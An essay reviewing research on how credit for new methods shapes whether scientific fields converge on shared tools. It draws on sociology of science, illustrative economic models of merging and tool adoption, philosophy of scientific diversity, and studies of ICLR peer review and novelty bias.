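# How rewards for new methods affect whether a research field settles on shared tools

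## What it means for a field to share its tools

Research fields differ in how much their members use the same tools. In experimental high-energy physics, groups from many institutes join one experiment and take their data from one detector. According to Knorr-Cetina's *How Superorganisms Change*, the physicists reach agreement early in such an experiment, when they fix the technology and decide which groups take part. The rest of the field cannot ignore the experiment's results, whether positive or negative.

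Early researchers in artificial intelligence did not share tools in this way. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) draws on 45 interviews and extensive archive material to trace the field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth, after which the leading figures each built their own programme. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, at Carnegie Mellon, wrote programs that imitated human problem-solving by rules of thumb. John McCarthy, first at MIT and later at Stanford, wanted machines to reason in formal logic. Marvin Minsky, also at MIT, expected intelligence to emerge from many small modules interacting. Frank Rosenblatt, at Cornell, built networks of artificial neurons. They demonstrated their programs on small puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, but success on a puzzle rarely carried over to harder problems, so no group could show the others that its approach was better.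 McCarthy spoke of "separate empires", whose members would start a discussion, get an idea from it and go off alone to work on it.

The way science gives credit may help explain why some fields end up like the physicists and others like the early AI laboratories. A researcher gains more by introducing a method than by testing, merging or maintaining existing ones. Whether this explanation holds depends partly on what one means by sharing a tool.

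### Methods, tools and the layers of a field

A method is a procedure for producing or analysing results, such as an algorithm, a laboratory technique or a scale for measuring depression. A tool is a method in a form that other people can use, such as a program, a reagent (a substance used to set off or detect a chemical reaction), a dataset or a printed questionnaire. Turning a method into a tool can take a lot of work. A researcher can publish an algorithm in four pages of mathematics, but nobody else can run it until someone writes the software, documents it and fixes what breaks.

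Consolidation is work that compares, merges, simplifies, documents or maintains existing methods instead of adding a new one. A field has converged when most researchers use the same few tools for the same job. Counting publications cannot measure convergence, because a field with five hundred published programs has still converged if nearly everyone uses the same three. Consolidation does not guarantee convergence, since researchers may keep using the tools they already have even after a careful comparison of twenty methods.

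A field can also converge in one respect and stay divided in another. It helps to keep four layers apart:

- Test data and measures. Groups that build translation programs can score them on the same sentences by the same rule, while the programs have little in common.
- Software and materials. Two groups can write in the same programming language, or order the same reagent, and do quite different things with it.
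- Methods. A laboratory can follow another's procedure and swap in a substitute for a reagent that it cannot get, to take an example from Peterson and Panofsky (2021), in *Self-correction in science*. The two laboratories then share a method without sharing all the materials.
- Theory. Most of the people at Dartmouth agreed that a machine would think by manipulating symbols one step at a time, and they still went home to incompatible methods.

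### Why science pays in recognition

The sociologist Robert Merton spent decades studying what scientists get in return for their results. He argued in 1957, and again in a 1988 essay, that they get recognition from qualified peers, which in turn brings income, promotion, staff and equipment. Scientists can establish a finding as their own only by making it public. Merton traced this arrangement to Henry Oldenburg, who edited the Royal Society's *Transactions* in the seventeenth century and had to persuade secretive investigators to publish. In return, the institution guaranteed that their discoveries would carry their names. The highest form of recognition is having an era named after you. The Nobel Prize ranks well below that, and a citation is the smallest form.

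If publication establishes ownership, scientists have a reason to publish first. Priority credit is the recognition that goes to whoever first publishes a result or method. Merton regarded the rush for it as a normal response to the values of science, one that can be explained without supposing that scientists are unusually vain.

Shared tools need maintenance, because software stops working when the systems underneath it change and stocks of a reagent run out. In this they differ from a theorem, which fits Merton's description of knowledge as a commons that no amount of use wears out. Someone who merges two rival programs, or spends a year repairing one, can't claim to have done something first, so priority credit offers no obvious way to reward them.

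The reward system also encourages shared tools to some extent. Researchers cite what they use, so inventors can earn more citations by making their methods easy to adopt. This incentive weakens once a method becomes widely accepted. Merton noted that some ideas and methods become so standard that people stop naming the source, a pattern he called "obliteration by incorporation". He thought that knowledgeable peers could often recognize the source anyway, but that recognition is probably less useful to a programmer whose next grant depends on a citation count than to a famous theorist.

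Priority and novelty also differ, though people often confuse them. Two laboratories racing to the same result both want priority and may well be using the same instruments, whereas a demand for novelty pushes them toward different approaches. In his essay *How should novelty be valued in science?*, the molecular biologist Cohen warned that researchers who must look as different as possible from their colleagues may leave every approach with too few people. He argued this from the philosophy and sociology of science and did not measure how researchers have distributed themselves across approaches, so it remains a prediction. But he also drew on the philosopher David Hull's point that scientists check a rival's results when they want to use them. A useful method can therefore get a fair amount of testing even if nobody earns credit for testing it.

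Merton was describing science in general. High-energy physicists want to be first as much as anyone at Dartmouth did, yet they share a detector. Priority credit alone cannot explain this, so something else must differ between the fields.

### Kuhn, Whitley and Collins on agreement

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, attributed agreement to paradigms. A paradigm, in Cohen's summary, is a coherent collection of claims, methods and teaching practices that guides researchers to the right questions. Students learn the tools along with the theory. Most research is then "normal science", work inside the paradigm, and scientists tolerate many results that do not fit before they abandon it. If Kuhn is right, a mature field should share all four layers more or less at once and replace them together, in rare "revolutions". A field without a paradigm should look like early AI. Extra rewards for novelty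 would do harm by tempting researchers to leave a paradigm before they have gained its benefits, which is roughly what Cohen fears.

Kuhn's account may be too tidy. In *Constructive Controversy and the Growth of Knowledge*, Rudwick found that normal science was often more inventive, and revolutions often less disruptive, than Kuhn's account allowed. He preferred Kuhn's original, more modest sense of a paradigm as a concrete piece of research that others take as a model. In that sense of the term, the prediction is much weaker, because researchers can all imitate one study and still disagree about theory.

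The sociologist Richard Whitley compared the sciences as organisations in which people work for reputation. He looked at two features of each field, mutual dependence and task uncertainty. Mutual dependence is how far researchers have to build on their colleagues' results and procedures, and how far they have to persuade those colleagues that their problem matters. Governments can increase it by centralising research funding. Task uncertainty is doubt about which problems are worth solving and about whether a technique will work the same way when different people use it. When doubt about techniques is high, procedures stay "tacit, personal and fluid", as Whitley put it in a phrase quoted by Peterson and Panofsky.

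Shared tools should then appear where researchers need each other's output and can rely on the techniques. Groups that don't need each other's output lose little by going their own way, however good the techniques are. If the techniques are unreliable, even groups that want to share a method end up with local versions of it. Whitley separated uncertainty about problems from uncertainty about techniques, so his account also allows for a field that shares its tools but disagrees about what to do with them.

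Peterson and Panofsky have some evidence on how the local versions arise. Between September 2018 and January 2019 they contacted all 189 members of the board of reviewing editors at the journal *Science* and interviewed 60 of them. These scientists hardly ever repeated a published experiment just to test it. They repeated it when they wanted to use it, keeping the parts they needed and changing the rest until it worked. Copying was more piecemeal in fields with less standardized procedures. One interviewee, a bioroboticist, said that people copy an exciting approach but also want something new, so some of them look for another way to do the same thing. The point about novelty rests on that one remark. The interviewees were also older and better placed than most scientists, and Peterson and Panofsky did not observe them at work. Still, the interviews give a believable account of how a method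 can split into different versions as it spreads.

In 1994 Randall Collins, another sociologist, asked why the natural sciences had, since about the seventeenth century, combined fast discovery with wide agreement on what they had discovered, and why the social sciences had not. He called the combination "high-consensus, rapid-discovery science" and attributed it to lineages of research technology. Researchers modify existing equipment, and the modified equipment produces new phenomena. Agreement follows because scientists win more prestige by moving on to the next discovery than by arguing about the last one. Collins ruled out observation and experiment as the explanation, since people did empirical research long before the seventeenth century and social scientists do plenty of it now. He thought the social sciences would probably never achieve the same combination without new research hardware.

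For Collins, then, the appetite for novelty helps produce consensus, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint about credit. The effect depends on what counts as new. Researchers keep the lineage going when they use the common instrument to find a new phenomenon, but they split it if they can earn the same credit by building another instrument for a familiar one.

Comparing high-energy physics with early AI cannot show which of these explanations is right, because all of them fit. The physicists have a theory they learned as students, experiments too big for one group, and a long line of accelerators and detectors. Early AI lacked a common theory of intelligence, and its computers were too weak to test the rival theories seriously, a point on which Koch and Peterson drew on Collins. Its main funder, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, gave a few elite laboratories two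 or three million dollars a year with few conditions, so no group much needed another's approval.

Fields that meet some of these conditions but not others make better tests. If researchers use the same instruments for years while still disagreeing about theory, Kuhn linked instruments and theory too closely. If reliable instruments exist but each group still builds its own because it needs nothing from the others, the evidence favors Whitley over Collins. If a funder forces groups to depend on one another but their methods settle only after a better machine arrives, the evidence favors Collins.

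### Peer evaluation and formal evaluation

Researchers also have to decide whether one method is better than another, and fields do this differently. Peterson and Panofsky distinguished an "organic" way of correcting errors from a formal one, and Koch and Peterson extended the distinction to how a field reaches agreement in general.

Organic evaluation is evaluation by peers. Three to five referees approve a paper, then each laboratory adopts the method or ignores it. Researchers weigh novelty, significance, robustness, cost and efficiency with no agreed way to trade one off against another, and the process can take years. Formal evaluation requires a central authority to choose one value, or very few, and a standard way of measuring it. The result is immediately clear to everyone, but it covers only what was chosen. Most fields use both. A microbiologist's colleagues may take years to judge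 her work on a bacterium, while a treatment based on that work has to pass a clear test on a schedule.

Early AI shows that outsiders may learn little about a researcher's work from that researcher's peers. Koch and Peterson cite a DARPA-commissioned history of the agency's AI programme in the 1980s. The programme's managers lacked the expertise to judge the work, and the grantees kept a code of silence to avoid embarrassing each other in front of them. The managers therefore judged the work by how nervous the speaker looked and how the other grantees reacted. DARPA later turned to benchmarks, each a fixed task, dataset and scoring rule used to compare competing methods.

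Formal evaluation makes a field converge in the test layer almost by definition, since two scores can be compared only if they come from the same data and the same measure. It doesn't determine whether the field converges in the method layer. Researchers may keep developing rival methods under a common test, or one approach may win so often that they drop the rest. Koch and Peterson argue that the second happened in AI with deep learning, and that the field became a monoculture, where one approach has crowded out the alternatives.

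Peers can value a method partly because it is new, but on a common benchmark a new method has to score higher than existing ones. Researchers get little credit under either kind of evaluation for documenting a program or merging two programs, because a manual doesn't raise a benchmark score and rarely impresses a referee.

The complaint about credit could therefore be right in two ways, or wrong. Rewards for novelty may prevent convergence, in which case researchers should keep using many different tools even where good common ones exist. The rewards may instead change which tools become shared. Researchers would then settle on common software and tests, which let them produce and publish new methods faster, and the methods would keep multiplying. Or the rewards may matter little compared with a funder's rules, a reliable instrument or researchers' need for one another's results, in which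 case those other causes should determine whether fields that reward novelty equally converge or stay divided.

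## How credit affects the choice to build, adopt or merge

Rewards affect a field's tools by influencing researchers' decisions. A researcher who improves a program must decide whether to publish the improvement separately or merge it into the version everyone already uses. A researcher who needs a program must decide which one to use. A simple model of each decision shows that credit affects the two differently. The numbers in these models are illustrative and not taken from any study.

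### Merging an improvement or publishing it separately

Suppose 100 people use a program and a researcher finds a way to make it more accurate. If she publishes the improvement as a new program, with its own name and paper, she earns 5 units of credit and 20 of the users adopt it. If she merges it into the shared program, she earns only 1 unit, but all 100 users get the improvement with the next update. Researchers who improved BLAST, a program for searching genetic sequences, faced roughly this choice.

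A separate program also costs her something. She has to fix bugs, answer emails and keep it running on new computers, whereas after a merge the shared program's maintainers do that work. Call the upkeep she saves *u*, in the same units as credit. She does better by merging if

1 + *u* > 5

which means that upkeep would have to cost her more than 4 units. In general, merging pays when the credit for a merged improvement plus the saved upkeep exceeds the credit for a separate one.

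The improvement also benefits users. If it is worth 0.1 units to each person who gets it, separate publication gives users 2 units in total and merging gives them 10. Upkeep would take 2 units of work from her if she publishes separately, or 3 from the maintainers if she merges. Merging therefore makes users 8 units better off and saves her 2, but adds 3 units of work for the maintainers, so the field gains 7. It still gains 3 after subtracting the 4 units of credit she gives up. She publishes separately anyway, because the 1 unit of credit from merging plus the 2 units of work saved is less than the 5 units of credit from publishing separately.

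The researcher may also want to merge her program when merging isn't worthwhile overall. If upkeep would take her 6 units, she would like to hand the program over. But suppose her code is so unlike the shared program that taking it on would take the maintainers 15 units. They would be right to refuse, because the users and the researcher together would gain only 14. So credit isn't necessarily the reason an improvement stays outside a shared tool.

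In practice *u* may be close to zero, because a researcher can abandon her program once the paper is out. Merging then saves her no work, and she compares 1 unit with 5. Researchers therefore have less private reason to merge when published software is easier to abandon.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that the choice is either-or. The researcher could publish first, collect her 5 units, and offer the improvement to the maintainers afterwards. Merging would then be worthwhile if 1 + *u* exceeded the work of rewriting her code to fit theirs. That condition is much easier to meet, though a researcher who has already abandoned the program may not meet it.

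The model also fixes the credit for merging at 1, but that credit depends on whom the users cite. Suppose that 4 of the 5 units for a separate program reward its novelty and the last unit comes from citations by its 20 users, at 0.05 each. If all 100 users of the shared program cited her for the merged improvement, she would earn 5 units from citations alone, and any saving in upkeep would make merging the better choice for her. A change in citation habits could therefore lead her to merge even if reviewers valued novelty as much as before.

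### Why users stay with a popular tool

Merging determines what the shared program contains, but people still have to use it. A tool can become more useful to each user as other people use it too, which is called a network effect. The economic history article *path dependence* gives the example of railways, where a track gauge is more valuable if more of the connecting lines use it. Users of the same research software can similarly exchange files and ask each other for help.

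Suppose a tool's value to a researcher is its quality plus 0.1 for each other user. A researcher who shares a tool with 50 others gets 5 units of value from those users. A new rival has no users yet, so she gains by switching alone only if its quality is higher by more than 5. If all 51 researchers switched together, each would still have 50 fellow users, so any improvement in quality would be a gain. If the rival is better by 2, everyone would gain 2 by switching together, but whoever switches first loses 3.

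Each person who moves leaves the old tool with one fewer user and the new tool with one more, so the quality advantage that the next person needs falls by 0.2. A rival that is better by 2 is not good enough to attract the first 16 people, but once they have moved, it is good enough for the seventeenth, and the others follow.

In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) analysed this problem for commercial products. When a transition has to be gradual, incompatibility with everyone else disproportionately harms early adopters. This can cause "excess inertia", where people keep an old standard although a change would be better. But a change also strands those who stay with the old standard, which can produce "excess momentum" toward the new one. In the example, once 40 of the 51 have left, each remaining user has only 10 fellow users, and even someone who prefers the old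 tool may have to give it up.

The trap depends on what people know about each other. Farrell and Saloner showed in an earlier paper, *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), that it doesn't arise among firms with complete information and identical preferences. If the 51 users decide in turn, the last would follow the other 50, the one before knows this, and so on back to the first, who can therefore move safely. But if the first is unsure what the others want, it can't count on them to follow. Researchers can ask each other, which may help, but they often need different things from a tool.

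Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, considered technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Early chance events can give one technology a lead that grows until the market is locked in to it, even though it may not be the efficient choice. Ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily undo the lock-in. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, had found that the overall outcome can be inefficient even when every individual choice is rational. In research, a program with many users can similarly become more reliable than a cleverer one with few users, because more people report its bugs.

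In these economic models, researchers can still leave an established tool. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, list converters and the use of several systems at once among the ways to make products compatible. If a file converter gave the rival tool's users four-fifths of the benefit they would get from sharing a tool with the old tool's 50 users, the rival would need an advantage of just over 1 instead of 5. But a converter also lets people stay on different tools with little inconvenience, so it makes switching easier without making agreement more likely.

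Suppose rewards for novelty lead researchers to publish 200 rivals to the common tool. If none is better by more than 5 and nobody organises a joint move, all 51 users keep using the common tool. The field has still converged, even with 201 published tools, because convergence depends on which tools people use and novelty rewards mainly affect how many are published.

The supply of new tools can still affect which tools researchers use in a young field, where no tool has a lead yet. If ten tools have five users each, a user gains only 0.4 units from the other four, and a slight difference in needs or taste is enough to keep the groups on separate tools. Maintenance matters too. If nobody earns credit for maintaining the common tool and it loses 1 unit of quality a year, a rival only as good as the common tool originally was will start to win users after a little more than five years.

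The more serious qualification is that referees may also reward users for novelty. If they give a researcher 3 extra units for analysing her data with a new method, a rival tool needs an advantage of just over 2, rather than 5, to attract her. Novelty rewards would then directly weaken the common tool's hold on users. If referees instead distrust unfamiliar methods, the required advantage rises.

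### How rewards for novelty can favor a standard tool

Most people who use a tool want credit for what they find with it, so Collins expected the desire to make discoveries to lead researchers to agree on common tools. A common tool lets them start sooner and makes a new result easier to recognise. If two laboratories measure a protein with the same procedure and get different results, they can at least rule out the procedure as the reason.

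Suppose a researcher has twelve months and can either build her own tool or learn the common one. Building takes eight months and earns 5 units of credit for a new method. Learning the common tool takes two months and earns no credit. With either tool, each finding then takes two months and earns *f* units. If she builds, she ends the year with a method and two findings, worth 5 + 2*f*. If she adopts the common tool, she ends it with five findings, worth 5*f*. Adopting earns more credit when *f* is more than about 1.7. If reviewers give only half credit for findings from an unfamiliar tool, because they have to judge the tool first, adopting earns more when *f* is above 1.25.

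Rewarding novelty can therefore encourage either building or adopting. If *f* is 2, she adopts the common tool. If reviewers then double the credit for new methods to 10 units, she builds her own, because building is worth 14 and adopting 10 (before the discount for unfamiliar tools). If they instead double the credit for new findings, adopting becomes even more attractive. Cancer researchers who took up recombinant DNA techniques (procedures for cutting and joining genes) in the 1980s may be an example of this kind of adoption.

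The argument assumes that the tool can still produce many findings. As more people use it, they answer the easy questions and compete for the same findings, and reviewers may become less impressed by results that anyone can now produce. When *f* has fallen far enough, researchers again benefit more from building something new. A field could therefore converge on a tool for a decade and then split among several, even if its journals' requirements stay the same.

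The argument also holds only if a usable common tool exists. The prospect of using other people's findings does not obviously reward anyone for building one, so a field may have strong demand for standard tools that no one supplies.

### The case for keeping several approaches

Philosophers of science have worked out when convergence on shared tools is undesirable, and some of them think that researchers' desire for credit helps a field avoid it in those cases.

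In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or they can guess and build models. They all agree that crystallography is more likely to work, so they all use it, and they have still not found the structure. The community would have done better to put some people on the less promising method. For the same reason, Kitcher was glad that a few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysical arguments seemed to rule it out.

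A prize can produce this split. Kitcher supposed that if a method succeeds, each person using it has an equal chance of winning. With *n* of *N* chemists on crystallography, one of them gains by moving to model-building if

*p*₂(*N* − *n* + 1) / (*N* − *n* + 1) > *p*₁(*n*) / *n*

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances that each method succeeds with the stated number of people. In his simplest case each additional person adds less than the one before, and the chance levels off at a ceiling. The chemists then settle in numbers roughly proportional to the ceilings.

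To put in some figures, let there be 90 chemists, with ceilings of 60% for crystallography and 30% for model-building, and suppose that 30 people are enough to bring either method close to its ceiling. The chemists settle at about 60 and 30, where each has a 1% chance of the prize. The community's chance of success is about 90%, against 60% if everyone had picked the better method. (Kitcher assumed, to keep the algebra simple, that the two methods cannot both succeed.)

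If a method needs a critical mass of researchers, a lone chemist who leaves crystallography for it achieves nothing, so in a large community everyone may stay. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory head who can move a whole group at once. This would also work for the 51 users of a popular tool, because if a head moved 16 of them, the rest would follow.

Kitcher conceded that scientists do not know these probabilities, but replied that they have a rough sense of when a method is overcrowded or has too few people to succeed, and that putting numbers on such judgments is an ordinary idealisation. For shared tools, his assumption about what earns credit matters more. His chemists win the prize for finding the structure, so they would gain nothing from a third method with no prospect of finding it. If journals give credit for a method because it is new, researchers will spread out whether or not the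 new methods are any good, and Kitcher's argument does not show that this is efficient. This is close to Cohen's worry about approaches with too few people.

Kitcher's prize is shared equally in expectation. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argued that science gives nearly all the credit to whoever finishes first because a second success usually brings society little additional benefit, and the priority rule allocates effort especially well in those conditions. Priority credit both creates variety and limits it. As Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, explains the argument, scientists still spread out across programmes under this rule, but more of them join the promising ones than if each programme were rewarded for its expected usefulness, because only the winners receive credit.

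Romero objects that the first scientist to finish is rewarded as if the result were reliable, when it may not be. Referees check a paper's methods without repeating the experiment. When scientists at the company Amgen tried to replicate 53 landmark papers in preclinical cancer research, they succeeded with 11%, and the papers that failed had been cited about as often as those that replicated. Because the first paper earns the credit, other scientists have little reason to test whether it was right.

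The other half of the assumption, that runners-up get nothing, also looks too strong. Hill and Stein analysed more than 1,600 races to publish in a databank of protein structures between 1999 and 2017. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), papers that came second received 21% fewer citations over five years but were only 2.6% less likely to be published. If runners-up still get that much credit, fear of losing a race should push fewer people out of crowded approaches than it would if the winner got all the credit. The figures come from one field with unusually clear races, so they may not apply to software or questionnaires.

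Strevens's argument is also harder to apply to tools, because it works where later successes add little. That is true of a second discovery of the same protein structure, but the person who repairs a program two years after its release may add more than its inventor did.

Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, studied communities that settle too early. In the kind of model he used, doctors choose between an old drug and a new one, and learn from their own patients and from the colleagues they are in touch with. Prescribing the old drug produces no new data about the new one. If everyone shares data, one unlucky run of results can persuade all the doctors to drop the new drug, and they then stop collecting the data that would have corrected them. In a sparser network, a few doctors don't see those results and keep prescribing the new drug, so the community takes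 longer to agree but is more often right.

Zollman argued that this variety should be temporary. He found that either limited information or stubborn initial beliefs could preserve it for long enough, but the two together preserved it indefinitely, so the community never reached the truth. Rewarding novelty also risks preserving variety indefinitely. The reward usefully encourages variety while the best method is unknown, but it continues to do so after everyone knows which method is best.

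This benefit may be rare. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*) pointed out that the drugs in Zollman's simulations had success rates of 0.5 and 0.501. They reran the 2007 version of the model with larger differences between the drugs, larger batches of data and up to 100 agents. Sparse networks did better only when there were few researchers, little data per round and almost no difference between the options. Otherwise, less communication only slowed learning.

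Zollman's historical example is also in doubt. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 subjects, using a method unsuited to detecting the kind that causes ulcers. On the usual account, his study led doctors to abandon the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found *Helicobacter pylori* in the 1980s. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's paper and found that researchers had already abandoned the idea. Earlier claims about particular bacteria had failed to replicate, and treatments aimed at stomach acid seemed to work. Zollman's model may still describe some communities, but the ulcer case no longer shows that too much communication misled researchers.

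### Observations that would separate these explanations

Two fields can end up with the same pattern of tools for different reasons, so the order of events matters more than the final count of tools. The most direct evidence would be the share of researchers who use each tool each year, compared with the number of new tools published. The complaint that credit for new methods keeps a field from settling on shared tools is much stronger if researchers spread out across more tools as more are published than if most keep using the same few.

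Cases in which the rewards for merging changed could test whether those rewards matter. If weak rewards are the obstacle, improvements should start to enter the shared tool when someone pays for integration or when contributors begin to get citations. If improvements still stay outside, the more likely causes are that maintainers cannot take on the work or that the code does not fit.

Users who keep an inferior tool may be locked in, or they may not know about the alternative, as in Zollman's model. A neutral comparison, meaning a test by people who invented none of the methods, can distinguish the two cases. Uninformed users should switch when they see the results. Locked-in users will agree that the rival is better but stay, and they should move only when a large group does or when someone writes a converter. However, a comparison that measures only accuracy will miss other good reasons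 to prefer a tool, such as a better manual.

If novelty rewards promote standard tools, researchers under the most pressure to produce new findings should be among the first to adopt them, without a funder's order, and their output should rise afterwards. If they adopt the tools only once a grant requires it, the adoption is due to the funder rather than to novelty rewards. The defence of variety implies that researchers should spread across methods while nobody knows which will work and drift toward one as the evidence comes in. If new methods keep arriving at the same rate long after the evidence is in, and few people test them against the old ones, the variety is not serving the purpose that Kitcher and Zollman had in mind.

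## What reviewers and funders reward

The models of tool choice assumed that a researcher earns more credit for a new method than for merging an improvement into an old one. Reviewers, journal editors and grant panels decide whether that is true. Machine learning is a convenient field for checking this. Its researchers publish mostly at conferences, and one of the largest, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), posts its reviews and decisions online, including those for rejected papers.

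### Novelty and acceptance at ICLR

In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked reviewers to score each paper separately for "technical novelty and significance" and "empirical novelty and significance". *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) selects the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on each scale, counting only papers whose reviewers closely agreed. ICLR had accepted 88 of the 100 papers with high technical scores and rejected 99 of the 100 with low ones. On the empirical scale, it had accepted 95 of the 100 high-scoring papers and rejected 99 of the 100 low-scoring ones.

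These figures probably exaggerate how much novelty helps a paper. Liu and Zhai wanted clear examples for testing software that measures novelty, so they left out papers with middling scores and papers that divided their reviewers. Those are the papers a committee really has to decide on. The two extreme groups could differ this much even if being slightly more novel gave a paper almost no advantage.

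The same reviewers also gave both the novelty scores and the recommendations that informed the decision. A reviewer who finds a serious error in a paper's experiments may lower all its scores, including novelty. The form made this harder to detect because it asked about novelty and significance together, so reviewers could not record that a paper was original but useless.

Liu and Zhai found evidence of this mixing when they tested eight automatic measures of novelty on the same papers. Seven agreed with the reviewers weakly or not at all. The eighth, RAG-Novelty, gives a language model a paper's title and abstract along with a summary of related work. Its rank correlation with the technical scores was 0.69, where 1 would mean that it ranked the papers in the same order as the reviewers did. Liu and Zhai then replaced each summary with one for a randomly chosen paper. This should have made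 the correlation much lower if the program was judging novelty against earlier work, but it was still 0.68. The program was apparently predicting which papers were good from their abstracts. Among accepted papers alone, its agreement with the reviewers disappeared.

Reviewers may still care a lot about novelty. If they think well of a paper because it is new, the scores would show the same pattern. The data mix novelty with general approval in unknown proportions. Authors can't separate the two either, but they can see in the public reviews that a paper with a clearly low novelty score is almost never accepted. That may be enough to discourage them from working on consolidation, whatever the true cause.

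Later ICLR forms asked about "contribution" instead. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports that a paper's overall rating correlates most strongly with its contribution score, followed by its soundness score. In principle, a reviewer could give a high contribution score for merging three programs into one.

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) collects remarks from ICLR 2026 reviews that suggest some reviewers give little credit for combining existing methods. One reviewer criticised a 3D object detection system as "primarily procedural integration of existing components". Another described a paper's contribution as a new combination and test of existing techniques "rather than the introduction of a new method", and added that readers might see it as "a large-scale engineering effort". The language model that extracted these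 remarks classed the second reviewer's comment about combination as criticism. A human annotator took it as praise, although that reviewer's other comments on the paper's originality were negative.

Sternlicht and colleagues chose the remarks as illustrations, so they don't show how often reviewers object to integration or how many papers fail because of it. Some of the other examples fit the complaint about credit less well. One reviewer marked down a new way of fine-tuning models because it was "extremely close" to an existing one, so a small variation on a known method does not automatically earn credit. Reviewers praised one paper for defining a new research problem and another for its use of historical archives, which suggests that researchers can satisfy a demand for novelty without adding a method.

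Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, read the reviews of 182 ICLR 2025 submissions whose reviewers had discussed novelty at length. They noticed that reviewers distinguish improvements in implementation from conceptual advances. This disadvantages people who maintain tools, since most of the work after a first release is implementation. But reviewers apply the distinction unevenly. When Afzal and colleagues used a language model to compare two human reviewers' novelty assessments of the same paper, the conclusions agreed only 62.8% of the time, so an author who invents a method can't rely on reviewers to recognise it as new.

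*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) examined 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. Among borderline papers, with average scores between 5 and 6, ICLR accepted 35.4% of those whose reviews were mostly positive in tone and 18.8% of those whose reviews were mostly negative. Borderline and low-scoring papers did better when their authors answered reviewers quickly and at length. Papers also available as preprints did better than those that were not.

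Jung and colleagues conclude that factors beyond novelty significantly shape acceptance. But some of their factors are not really alternatives to novelty. A review may be negative in tone because the reviewer thinks the paper is unoriginal, and authors may answer quickly because the objections are easy to meet. The effect of timing is also smaller than it first looks. ICLR accepted 44% of papers submitted at least a week before the deadline, against 38.9% overall, but it also accepted about 43% of those submitted at the last minute. Still, the study does show that acceptance depends on much besides novelty, and several of the other influences, such as clear writing, would help a consolidation paper as much as any other.

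Reviewers don't favour papers that go on to displace earlier work. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compares ICLR review scores with "disruptiveness", which is roughly how far later researchers build on a paper instead of on the work it cites. The correlations were within 0.005 of zero, and the most disruptive tenth included 10.3% of rejected papers and 9.5% of accepted ones. Kitcher's defence of variety depends on credit going to approaches with some prospect of success, and these scores do not seem to pick out the approaches that later take over. However, a useful paper can score badly on disruptiveness if it improves a shared program and everyone goes on citing the original.

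### Unusual research in other sciences

Outside machine learning, by contrast, much of the research on novelty suggests that it puts scientists at a disadvantage. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied 661,643 papers published in 2001 across all disciplines. They checked whether each paper's reference list contained any pair of journals that had never appeared together in a reference list before. They gave a new pair more weight if other researchers rarely cited the two journals alongside the same third journals. One highly novel paper showed that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks an enzyme involved in switching genes on and off. It was the first paper to cite a journal on gene expression together with journals of psychiatry.

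By this measure, 89% of papers had no new pair. Wang and colleagues classed the top 1% of papers in each field as highly novel and the other papers with a new pair as moderately novel. They tracked citations for fifteen years and compared papers in the same field with similar numbers of authors and references.

Highly novel papers had 57% higher odds than ordinary papers of ending up among the most cited 1% in their field. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of this, a highly novel one has about a 1.6% chance. Novelty was also risky, because highly novel papers had 15% higher odds of landing in the least cited tenth instead of in the middle. In the first two years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited, and they became clearly more likely only from the fourth year. Most of their extra citations came from other fields. In their own field, they had no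 better odds of being top-cited than ordinary papers did, even after fifteen years.

Journals seem to treat novel papers less well at first. Highly novel papers appeared in journals whose impact factor (how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles) was about 17% lower than for comparable ordinary papers. For moderately novel papers, the gap was about 10%. A young researcher whose next job depends on the last three years of publications would have good reason to avoid writing novel papers.

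Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, studied peer-review files from 49 journals in the life and physical sciences and reached a different conclusion. They too measured novelty by unusual combinations of journals in the references. Editors were more likely to accept the more novel manuscripts, even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic about less novel ones. This suggests that some of the preference for novelty comes from editors and would not show up in reviewers' scores.

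The two findings can both be true. Teplitskiy and colleagues compared manuscripts submitted to the journals in their sample, whereas Wang and colleagues knew only where papers were published. If researchers tend to submit unusual papers to less prominent journals, each journal could favor novelty among the manuscripts it receives even though novel papers appear in less prominent journals on average.

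Grant reviewers judge research before anyone has done it, which may make them more cautious. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this in a real competition for research on an endocrine disease at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers from inside and outside the disease's field, and each scored 15 of the 150 proposals, assigned at random, on a ten-point scale, for a total of 2,130 scores. Applicants and evaluators did not know who the others were, and evaluators did not know who else was scoring. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by counting the pairs of medical subject terms describing it that had never occurred together in the PubMed database.

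In their straight-line estimate, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points below the least novel one. They based this on the 689 scores for which they had details such as the applicant's publications and citations. A straight line fits the pattern poorly, though, because the most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the drop, and among the least novel proposals scores rose with novelty.

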